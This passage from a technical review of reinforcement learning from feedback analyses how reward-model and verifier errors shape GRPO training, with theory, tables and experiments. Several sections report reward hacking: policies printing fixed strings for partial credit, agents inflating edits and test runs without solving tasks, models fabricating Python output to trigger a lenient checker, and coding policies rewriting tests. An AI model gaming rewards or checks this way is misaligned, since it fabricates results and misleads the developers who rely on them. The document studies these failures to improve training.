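| Policy first imitated UltraFeedback answers | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
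| Different ground truth model | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Different normalisation | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

With six proxies, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The correlation for variance alone does so only in the first experiment. In the third, the five trained reward models had nearly equal variances, so variance could explain little.

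Variance correlated much better with the gain in proxy reward, at 0.982 in the main experiment. Part of this correlation is automatic, because when a proxy's scores are more widely spread, the same change in the policy produces a larger rise in proxy reward.

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. For a Llama-3.2-1B model trained to imitate UltraFeedback answers, a reward model that scores 74.5 on RewardBench produced the largest gain in true reward (0.320), while one that scores 90.9 produced a gain of 0.278. For the version of Llama-3.2-1B that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, the lower-scoring reward model produced a gain of 0.097 and the higher-scoring one a gain of 0.124. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise reports that a higher RewardBench score doesn't necessarily lead to better results after RLHF.

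High variance did not help without accuracy. The fourth reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in proxy reward for all three policies in the main comparison, but it never produced the largest gain in true reward.

### How long the advantage lasts

ArmoRM's variance was lower than that of any of the five trained proxies. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. But the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies, and with enough training it could fall because of reward hacking. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with a smaller KL distance from the initial policy. A developer may therefore do better with a less accurate proxy for a short run, but accuracy matters more in a longer one.

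The theorems that compare fast and slow reward models make assumptions that don't hold in real training. They give every output its own trainable number, so learning about one output or prompt has no direct effect on the others. In a neural network, a prompt with almost no reward variance can still benefit from what the policy learns on similar prompts. The theorems also assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas Razin and colleagues trained with two sampled outputs per prompt. Sampling makes low variance a bigger problem, because the noise in the gradient estimate can be larger than the gradient itself. The general lower bound on training time also assumes exact gradients, but it doesn't require a separate number for each output.

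None of this applies to best-of-$n$ sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly is therefore optimal for best-of-$n$, however close its scores are. But success in best-of-$n$ may not carry over to training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes three reward models that did about equally well in best-of-$n$, but two of them soon led to reward hacking under PPO.

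### Scale, and what GRPO does to it

In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all the rewards by a constant didn't change the trends, even though multiplying by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold. They point out that rescaling amplifies noise as well as signal. Adam, the usual optimiser, probably also limits the effect of rescaling, because it already normalises the size of the overall update. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) explains that, even with this normalisation, a prompt whose rewards vary little contributes almost nothing compared with the other prompts in its batch.

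GRPO rescales each prompt's scores separately, which a single constant can't do. In a group of two outputs, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give advantages of +1 and −1, and so do 0.51 and 0.49. Multiplying a prompt's scores by 0.001 leaves GRPO's advantages almost unchanged, so apart from the KL penalty, the shrunken ArmoRM should train a policy about as fast as ArmoRM itself. The main experiment used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each output's score with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the spread. Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with the public reward models, so they never tested whether it speeds up training with the slow but perfectly accurate proxy.

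The division doesn't make variance irrelevant, however. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out its effect for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of $G$ outputs pass, the update for the prompt is

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions that make the passing and failing outputs more likely, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. A group in which half the outputs pass has $\sigma=0.5$, and one in which 5 per cent pass has $\sigma\approx0.22$. The evenly split group therefore gets 2.3 times the weight with the division and 5.3 times without it.

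At a pass rate of 5 per cent, about 66 per cent of groups of eight contain only passes or only failures, so they produce no update with or without the division. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44 per cent across 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates.

For graded rewards, the division can also magnify trivial differences, as it did with Chang and colleagues' noisy judge. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses groups in which every attempt at a task fails and the rewards differ only by a small bonus. GRPO's division cancels the bonus's coefficient, so a term the designer meant to be minor produced advantages of magnitude 5 to 9.

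Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to apply the theory in GRPO in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*. (This is not the Yang who led *Rubric Dropout*.) Their method maximizes the variance of the scores in each group without changing the mean, reversing the order of any pair or moving a score outside the allowed range. In runs with Pythia and two public reward models, each repeated four times, it raised the ground truth reward faster than ordinary GRPO.

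Greater variance alone can't explain this, because GRPO divides by the spread of the new scores. But the division preserves their relative spacing, which the method also changes. If four equally likely outputs score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method changes the scores to 1, 1, 0.2 and 0, making a graded reward close to pass or fail. The advantage of the second output then rises from 0.2 to about 1, while that of the first falls from 1.4 to about 1.

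## Reward errors that harm, do nothing or help

Ranking accuracy and reward variance each summarize a proxy in one number. Shang and colleagues instead analyzed how individual errors affect the ground truth reward during training. They found that many errors make no difference under policy gradient methods, and a few help by keeping the policy from settling on outputs that are decent but far from the best.

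### How an output gains probability

The analysis covers a single prompt and a simplified policy. Each output $y$ has a fixed list of numbers $\phi(y)$, called its features, which stand for the way a model represents it. Training adjusts a list of weights, and combining the weights with the features gives the output's *logit* $\ell(y)$. The output's probability is proportional to $e^{\ell(y)}$. With exact gradients and infinitely small steps, the logit changes at the rate

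$$\frac{d\,\ell(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

where $A(y)=r_P(y)-V_P(\pi)$ is the advantage. The first term is the output's own push, its probability times its advantage. The sum is spillover from other outputs. If $z$ has similar features to $y$, the inner product is positive, and reinforcing $z$ also raises $y$.

Suppose for now that all features are unrelated and have length 1. Then there is no spillover, and the logit of an output $y$ changes at the rate $\pi(y)A(y)$. An error in the proxy reward for $y$ can affect training in two ways, by changing the advantage of $y$ itself or by shifting the average $V_P$ against which training compares every other output. Both effects are small if the policy rarely produces $y$.

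### Five kinds of error

| Error | Usual effect on the ground truth reward |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the policy's average | Almost none |
| A wrong score on an output the policy almost never produces | Almost none, at least for a while |
| A bad output scored above the best one | Can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad output scored between the average and the best, and likelier than the best | Can stall learning |
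| A mediocre output scored low | Can speed learning up |

Proxy errors among outputs that score below the policy's average proxy reward, $V_P$, are harmless because training makes those outputs less likely anyway. A proxy that scores a useless answer 0.3 and a dangerous one 0.4 ranks them in the wrong order, but if $V_P$ is 0.6, both become less likely. With exact gradients, $V_P$ never falls, so an output that starts below the average stays below it.

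Errors on rare outputs are harmless for a more limited time. If features have length at most 1 and the proxy is wrong by at most $\Delta$, the policy at time $T$ is within $\varepsilon$ (in total variation distance) of the one that the correct reward would have produced, provided that the wrongly scored outputs start with a combined probability of at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10T}}$$

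That is about one in a million for $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\Delta=1$ and $T=1$, and one in 24 billion for $T=2$. The guarantee is therefore of little use for long runs, in which a rare output with the highest proxy score can eventually receive most of the probability, as the poor output did in the three-output example.

Researchers have long known about the error that leads to reward hacking. The cases in the last two rows of the table both result from a single, less familiar mechanism, in which a policy is drawn toward mediocre outputs.

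### Attraction to a mediocre output

In one example, a prompt has one best output, one mediocre output and 69 bad ones, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 respectively. The policy's average reward starts at −0.44. In the lower half of the table, the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre output −1, which lowers the starting average to −0.98.

| | Best | Mediocre | Each bad output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
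| **Correct rewards** | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Advantage | 1.44 | 1.24 | −0.56 |
| Push on the logit | 0.0144 | 0.372 | −0.0056 |
| **Mediocre output scored low** | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage | 1.98 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Push on the logit | 0.0198 | −0.006 | −0.0002 |

Under the correct rewards, training raises the mediocre output's logit about 26 times as fast as the best output's, because the policy produces the mediocre output 30 times as often. An output gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the policy's average logit. The best output has the largest advantage, but its logit rises at 0.0144 while the average rises at 0.108, so it loses probability.

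By about time 9, the policy produces the mediocre output 90 per cent of the time, and the best output's probability has fallen below 0.2 per cent. Progress then almost stops. The average reward is now close to 0.8, so the mediocre output has little advantage left, and the best output is too rare for its advantage to have much effect. At time 1,000 the best output's probability is about 1 in 100,000 and still falling.

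When the mediocre output is scored −1, only the best output has a positive advantage, and its probability reaches 90 per cent at about time 58. The error raises $V_G$ well above 0.8, while the correct reward doesn't raise it that far even by time 1,000. But $V_G$ first falls from −0.44 to about −0.5, because the mediocre output loses probability partly to bad ones, and it stays below its starting value for most of those 58 units. By time 9 the correct reward has raised $V_G$ to about 0.6, so a developer who stopped then would be much better off with the correct reward.

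Changing the labels in the same calculation gives an example of a harmful error. Suppose the output that starts at 30 per cent is really as bad as the others, but a lenient judge scores it 0.8. The best output still has the highest proxy score, so the policy that maximises the proxy would always produce it. But training moves the policy towards the bad output and keeps it there, with $V_G$ close to −1.

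Choosing the proxy with the higher initial reward variance would have been a mistake here. The initial variance is about 0.70 under the correct rewards and 0.04 under the mistaken ones. Shang and colleagues point out that the variance under the correct rewards collapses later, once the policy has concentrated on the mediocre output, and that this collapse slows training.

### How long the delay can last

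The theorem compares how long training takes to bring $V_G$ close to its maximum under the correct reward and under a proxy that scores the mediocre output as low as a bad one. Training with the correct reward can be slower by an arbitrarily large amount if the best output is rare enough at the start.

The proof shows that the time under the correct reward grows at least as fast as $\pi_{\text{init}}(y_\star)^{-14/13}$, where $y_\star$ is the best output, while the time under the mistaken proxy grows at most as fast as $\pi_{\text{init}}(y_\star)^{-1}$. The difference between the two times can be as large as you like, but because the exponents are close, the best output has to start about 8,000 times rarer to double the guaranteed ratio between them. The formal conditions are also narrow. With a mediocre reward of 0.8, the bad outputs must have a combined starting probability between 4 and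 8 per cent, so the theorem applies only to policies that already produce the mediocre output more than nine times in ten. The worked example doesn't meet this condition, and neither do Shang and colleagues' simulations, in which the mediocre output starts at 50 per cent and the best at 5, 10 or 15 per cent. The policy still stalled in those simulations, with both exact and sampled gradients, and it stalled for longer when the best output started rarer.

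Real delays can be far longer than this lower bound. The attraction was already known. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) credits Mei and colleagues with identifying it in 2020 and calls it a "gravity well". *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) cites a proof that policy gradient can take exponential time to leave a suboptimal output, even with exact gradients. It proposes changing the update rather than the reward. The new update gates each output's contribution by the product of its advantage and its surprisal, which is higher for less likely outputs, so a rare success counts for more than a common, mildly good answer.

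### Similar outputs

The spillover term can reverse these conclusions. If the best and mediocre outputs in the example have an inner product of 0.5, the push on the best output's logit under the correct rewards becomes $0.0144+0.5\times0.372\approx0.20$, about 14 times what it was, because training towards the mediocre output also raises the best output's logit. With an inner product of −0.5, the push is about −0.17, so each step towards the mediocre output lowers the best output's logit.

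Shang and colleagues proved results for both cases.

- When the inner product is negative, the delay grows faster as the best output gets rarer. For some starting policies $V_G$ never rises above the mediocre reward, even though there are weights that would make the best output almost certain.
- When it is positive, under some further conditions on the lengths of the features, the mediocre output doesn't hold training back.
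- When the two outputs are extremely similar, scoring the mediocre one low is a harmful error. Training then pushes the best output down along with it, and the policy never gets close to the maximum.

So whether a developer should reward a half-right answer depends on whether it is a step towards a right one. A proof with one gap probably shares most of its features with the complete proof, while a confident guess at the final answer may share very few. Nobody can determine these inner products for a large language model in advance, and the model's features change during training, which the theory doesn't account for.

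### Errors that reach the advantages

An experiment with shopping agents supports the idea that an error matters only through the advantages it changes. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on WebShop, a simulated online store where the task is to buy an item that meets a list of requirements. Running the store's code shows whether a purchase succeeded. A cheaper alternative is a world model, a language model that predicts the store's pages and whether the purchase succeeds, but its predictions are sometimes wrong.

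They replayed 9,216 attempts, in groups of eight, through the real code. The world model had mislabelled 4.4 to 14.0 per cent of them, depending on the checkpoint. Of the 434 groups with at least one wrong label, 422 had different GRPO advantages once the labels were corrected. In the other 12, every label was wrong in the same direction, such as eight predicted successes that were all failures, so the advantages were zero before and after the correction.

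In another set of environments, a judging model disagreed with a code-based check on 1,147 of 1,152 labels. But in 139 of the 144 groups, the advantages were zero with either set of labels. The judge's errors in those groups did no harm, although the policy couldn't have learned anything from the groups with correct labels either.

A wrong score can also flip the sign of an advantage. Mao and colleagues give an example with three attempts, rewarded 0, 0.8 and 1. The average is 0.6, so training reinforces the middle attempt. If its reward is 0.2 instead, the order stays the same, but the average falls to 0.4 and training discourages it. The same change helps in the worked example, and here it happens without misordering any pair.

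They then used the idea to decide which groups to check when they could run only a quarter of them through the real code. Choosing the groups whose advantages were most likely to change gave a policy that solved 62.0 per cent of 500 development tasks, compared with 58.2 per cent for choosing the groups most likely to have wrong labels and 55.0 per cent for choosing at random. Each figure comes from a single training run.

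### Harm-aware accuracy

Ranking accuracy counts every misordered pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues propose a version that forgives errors below the policy's average. For a prompt with one preferred output $y^+$ and one or more rejected outputs $y_k^-$, *harm-aware accuracy* counts the reward model as correct if

$$\max_k\, r_P(x,y_k^-)\;<\;\max\big\{r_P(x,y^+),\ \bar V_P(x)\big\}$$

where $\bar V_P(x)$ is the average proxy reward of a few outputs that the initial policy produces for that prompt (they used ten). If a reward model gives the preferred output 0.3 and the rejected one 0.4, ordinary accuracy counts a mistake. Harm-aware accuracy counts one only if the policy's average is 0.4 or less, because only then could training start to reinforce the rejected output.

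The measure depends on the policy, as it should according to the theory, but it has an obvious loophole. A reward model that scored every benchmark output below the policy's own outputs would get a perfect score, regardless of how it ordered the benchmark outputs.

To test it, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, three runs each, on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model ArmoRM again served as the ground truth. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the gain in true reward, calculated from the published results. It also gives the share of the best possible gain that a developer would lose by picking the most accurate reward model.

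| Initial policy | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, ordinary | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | just under 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy does better for the two Llama policies, where it identifies the best of the 13 reward models. It is no real help for the OLMo policy. For Qwen, the two measures are nearly the same, probably because an untrained base model's outputs score so low that few misordered pairs fall below its average. None of the correlations reaches 0.4, and with 13 reward models a correlation would have to be about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Shang and colleagues call robust evaluation of reward models an open problem.

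They also tried giving less weight to pairs the policy was unlikely to produce, since errors on rare outputs should matter less, but that didn't help consistently. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts made every version much less predictive, and for some policies the correlation was negative.

Any such measure can miss a lot, as the results for one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, show. It ranked 82.8 per cent of the training pairs correctly, sixth of the 13, and produced the largest gain of all for the OLMo policy. But the smaller Llama policy collapsed when trained with it, and a GPT judge preferred that policy's answers to those of the untrained version less than 1 per cent of the time. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the collapse, since it placed this reward model in the middle of the list for the Llama policy.

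### Partial credit for two constraints

Developers often have to decide whether to reward an output that meets only some of the requirements. If the goal is a fully correct output, partial credit is a deliberate reward error, and the theory predicts when it will be harmful.

Suppose a prompt has two constraints, and the policy meets only the easier one 40 per cent of the time, both 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise neither. If each constraint earns half a point, the average reward is 0.21. If we treat each type of answer as a single output, the push on it is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That is $0.40\times0.29\approx0.116$ for half-right answers and $0.01\times0.79\approx0.008$ for fully right ones, about 15 times weaker. If only fully right answers earn a point, training reinforces only those.

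Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, adding the same pair of IFBench constraints to every prompt. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. At the start, the policy met one of these constraints far more often than the other. With partial credit it learned only the easier one, whereas a strict reward for meeting both could teach it both. A second pair required exactly 13 numbers and each word on a new line. The policy initially met these two about equally often, and both rewards worked well. Llama and OLMo policies behaved the same way on pairs chosen for them.

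However, the strict reward taught both constraints in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither. The outcome varied even with the same random seed, because it depended on whether the policy happened to produce enough fully correct outputs early in training. Shang and colleagues also chose the pairs to show representative behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how common the problem is.

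The prediction did not hold for two further pairs. In each, one constraint again started out much more likely to be met than the other, but partial credit taught both quickly. The strict reward taught both constraints in one pair but neither in the other pair, whose constraints the policy almost never met together at the start. Starting probabilities alone evidently don't determine how easy a constraint is to learn. One possible reason is spillover, where practice at one constraint helps with another.

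### When full success is out of reach

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that the initial policy never solves. They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each puzzle and never wrote a program that passed all the tests.

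They compared three rewards on 742 of these puzzles:

1. With a strict reward for passing every test, training got nowhere, since every group had equal scores.
2. With credit for the share of tests passed, the policy improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than 1 program in 10,000 passed every test.
3. With partial credit first and the strict reward afterwards, the policy stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps. Then its success rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

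The second result looks like attraction to mediocre outputs, although Sun and colleagues didn't test for that. The third worked because the warm-up made full success just common enough to sample. Each of their training steps used 768 outputs, so even with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, most steps would include a full success for the strict reward to reinforce.

The warm-up also made training faster and steadier on another puzzle family, where the policy occasionally succeeded from the start. It failed on a harder family, where the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program ever passed them all. Practice on some easier puzzles could replace the warm-up. The policy almost completely mastered the target family, which is about finding patterns, after training first on puzzles about matching colour patterns, but not after training on equally difficult puzzles that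 treat the colours as binary numbers. This fits the idea that reinforcing one output helps another only when the two are alike.

### A rule for partial credit

These results are compatible. Partial credit is worth giving while the policy almost never produces fully correct outputs and partly correct ones lead towards them. Once fully correct outputs appear regularly, a strict reward is safer, especially if partly correct outputs are much more common. A developer can estimate both frequencies by sampling from the policy before training, and can repeat the check during training to decide when to switch.

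Judging whether a partial success is a step toward a full solution is harder. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in the language Lua, with a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The policy learned to collect the 0.2 by announcing a "draft" and then submitting a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". *What Broke & Why* reports a similar failure with a 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't yet fix real software bugs. Points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a patch gave GRPO differences in reward to learn from, and the policy did more of all three without solving any more tasks. Unlike a program that prints "0", which shares almost nothing with a correct solution, one that passes seven tests out of ten may need only a small repair.

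Step-by-step scores can reward real progress. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a process reward model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They found that the policy combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference solutions. Policies can also exploit process reward models, as the collapses under step scores showed.

When the policy can already solve many of its training tasks, the choice between partial credit and a strict reward may matter little. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared credit per test with a strict reward on ordinary programming problems. Partial credit was clearly ahead early in training, but most of its advantage was gone by the end. It was slightly better when the policy had one attempt at a problem and worse when it had many. The sets of training tasks that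 a 7-billion-parameter policy learned to solve under the two rewards differed by only 97 tasks, so partial credit hadn't helped the policy solve problems that it couldn't learn to solve with the strict reward.

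## Random and systematic errors in verifiers

A developer who wants to apply Shang and colleagues' theory has to know which outputs the proxy scores wrongly, but audits of verifiers usually report only how often the verdicts are wrong. These error rates predict the course of training fairly well if the errors are *random*, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is right or wrong. The rates predict it badly if the errors are *systematic*, meaning that they depend on what the prompt or output contains, because the policy can then learn to trigger or avoid the errors.

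### What random errors do to the advantages

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves under random errors. Suppose a verifier accepts right outputs with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and wrong ones with probability FPR (the false positive rate). *Youden's index* is the difference between the two:

$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}=1-\mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

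where FNR is the false negative rate. A perfect verifier has $J=1$. A verifier that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has $J=0$, and one that accepts wrong outputs more often has a negative $J$.

If a share $p$ of the policy's outputs for a prompt is wrong, the verifier accepts a share

$$q=(1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR}+p\,\mathrm{FPR}=\mathrm{TPR}-Jp$$

The rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO subtracts $q$ from each reward and divides by $\sigma$, which gives these average advantages:

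$$\text{right: }\ \frac{\mathrm{TPR}-q}{\sigma}=\frac{Jp}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad\text{wrong: }\ \frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q}{\sigma}=-\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

The gap between them is $J/\sigma$.

A verifier that accepts 10 per cent of wrong outputs and rejects 20 per cent of right ones has $J=0.7$. If half of the outputs are wrong, it accepts a fraction $0.8-0.35=0.45$ of all outputs, and $\sigma\approx0.497$. The gap is then $0.7/0.497\approx1.41$. With an error-free verifier it would be $1/0.5=2$, so the errors reduce the gap by about 30 per cent.

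To turn the gap into a speed, suppose that a single trainable number sets $p$. The push on that number is $p(1-p)$ times the gap, and $p$ itself moves by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of the number. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If there are several different right and wrong outputs, the equation gains another positive factor, which alters the speed but not the direction.

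Every factor on the right-hand side except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong outputs shrinks towards zero, provided the policy produces a correct output at least occasionally. If $J$ is zero, training doesn't push the policy in either direction, and if $J$ is negative, wrong outputs take over. Rad and colleagues therefore say that errors with a positive $J$ change the rate of learning but not its outcome, and that training needs roughly twice as many steps at $J=0.5$.

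That estimate applies to a policy that is wrong about half the time, and the slowdown gets worse as the policy improves. With the verifier in the example, learning runs at 70 per cent of the clean speed when half of the outputs are wrong, but at only 36 per cent when one in twenty is. Near the end of clean training almost all rewards are 1, so $\sigma$ is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the few failures. False negatives keep $\sigma$ large, so the division magnifies failures less. In the long run the share of wrong outputs, $p$, falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives and $1/t$ with them.

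A KL penalty does let random errors change the fate. Right outputs now earn TPR on average and wrong ones FPR, so by the formula for the optimal policy, the penalty allows the odds of a right output to rise by a factor of $e^{J/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 22,000 for a clean verifier, 1,100 for $J=0.7$ and 20 for $J=0.3$. A policy that starts with 10 per cent of its outputs right can then reach 99.96, 99.2 and 69 per cent respectively, however long it trains. (These figures leave out GRPO's division by $\sigma$. Rad and colleagues show that with the division, too, $p$ settles at a value between zero and its starting point.)

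### Flipping verdicts on purpose

They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems while randomly flipping the test suite's verdicts. Training used groups of eight outputs and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of 594 other problems. The table gives its accuracy on those problems after two epochs, averaged over five runs.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy (%) |
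|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The direction changes at zero, as predicted. But every noisy run ended below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether longer training would have closed the gap.

At $J=0.3$, false positives do more harm than false negatives, which the equation can explain. If every problem starts at the average accuracy, the advantage gap is 1.56 in the run with false negatives and 0.68 in the run with false positives. The gaps would be equal if the policy were right half the time, so false positives are the worse random error on problems harder than that, and false negatives are worse on easier ones.

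Other rows fit less well. The equation gives a starting gap of 1.54 at $J=0.7$, no larger than the 1.56, yet that run gained almost twice as much, probably because the theory assumes very large groups. When the verifier rejects 70 per cent of the right outputs, about 73 per cent of groups of eight contain no accepted output and produce no update. The run at $J=-0.1$ also collapses much faster than the theory predicts, given that its push towards wrong outputs starts about 15 times weaker than the clean run's push towards right ones. Rad and colleagues suspect that the outputs grew until they hit the length limit, where the training software scores them zero, which would have lowered $J$ further.

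### Delay, plateau and collapse

Real verifiers' errors are rarely random. A rule-based checker that rejects 45° when the reference is π/4 will do so every time, and a judging model that accepts an empty answer once will probably accept the next one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which software can check exactly. They added one error at a time to a perfect checker and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, with new problems at each step. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 further problems.

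| Error added to the checker | Qwen (%) | OLMo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Untrained model* | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
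| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed training. When the checker rejected right answers containing a LaTeX marker, the policies first dropped the marker and then learned normally. Even a checker that rejected every right answer written in English, and so started with a false negative rate close to 1, only caused a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misidentify the language. But if a checker rejects every answer to one kind of question, nothing the policy writes will earn a reward on those questions. "Delay" also understates the effect on OLMo's run with 50 per cent random false negatives, which was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped.

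Accuracy plateaued when the checker accepted near misses. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policies gave. Almost all rewards were then 1, which left no advantages to learn from. The policies kept the accuracy they had because getting close to the answer doesn't conflict with getting it right.

Egashira and colleagues then made this checker stricter by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer mistakes, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the reward pushed them to guess consistently high or low. Removing half of a verifier's errors can therefore do harm if the remaining errors are all in the same direction.

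**Collapse.** The two checkers that accepted a particular word had the same flaw but led to very different results. A policy could have satisfied either one by adding the word to an otherwise unchanged answer. The policies trained with "Certainly" more or less did this, and the arithmetic that followed the word was mostly correct. Those trained with "python" learned to write code and make up its output. For the sum above, one answered −33.0534 instead of the correct 79.637.

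The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Combining errors had less predictable effects. When the checker rejected English and also accepted "Certainly", Qwen was only delayed, because its Chinese answers didn't contain the word, but OLMo collapsed completely.

### Why J misses the collapse

The "python" checker never rejects a correct answer, so its TPR is always 1 and its $J$ can't fall below zero. According to Rad and colleagues' equation, the policy should have kept improving until the checker accepted everything.

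Suppose a policy reasons step by step in 90 per cent of its outputs and gets 25 per cent of those right. In the other 10 per cent it writes Python and makes up the result, and only 5 per cent of those are right, so $V_G=0.23$ overall. The checker accepts every Python output, which means it accepts 12 per cent of all wrong outputs. This gives $J=0.88$, which is better than the 0.7 of the earlier example. But because Python is always rewarded and reasoning is rewarded only 25 per cent of the time, training moves the policy towards Python, and $V_G$ falls towards 0.05.

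If the trigger were "Certainly" instead, and outputs that begin with it were right 40 per cent of the time, the same process would raise $V_G$ to about 0.4 and keep it there. The equation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong output. When the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong output, its average acceptance rate for wrong outputs is a poor predictor of how the policy will change.

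Egashira and colleagues measure the difference between the two triggers with what they call *conditional advantage*. For a trigger $t$, it is the average advantage that the outputs containing $t$ would have received from the ground truth reward:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A_G(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs containing the trigger and $A_G$ is the advantage computed from $r_G$. In the example, "python" has a conditional advantage of $(0.05-0.23)/0.42\approx-0.43$.

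To test whether this number predicts the outcome, they trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any output containing a certain three-token phrase. Each phrase had appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of the model's outputs before this training.

| Phrase | Share of initial outputs | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
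| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Rewarding phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau, whether they were common or less common at the start, because the policy picked them up while it was learning to answer correctly. When the conditional advantage was negative, the effect depended heavily on the phrase's initial frequency. Rewarding "reason step by" led the policy to repeat its instructions over and over instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similarly negative conditional advantage but was less common, and the policy stopped using it before it did any damage.

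Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. This product is a reasonable guide to which negative phrases are dangerous, but it doesn't work for comparing negative phrases with positive ones. "Add the first" and "let me verify" have products of similar size, yet only "add the first" caused a plateau. Egashira and colleagues treat conditional advantage and initial frequency as separate factors.

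To use the predictor, a developer must already suspect the trigger and have true rewards to compute $C(t)$. The experiment had only one run per phrase, and a time limit ended 18 of the 51 runs early.

### Which errors a policy can exploit

As with the coding policies that rewrote their tests, a policy can exploit a false positive only if it happens to produce the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the trigger "python" while solving these sums, so the checker that ruined the other two models did not harm it. Chance also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs against one judging model, five of which collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

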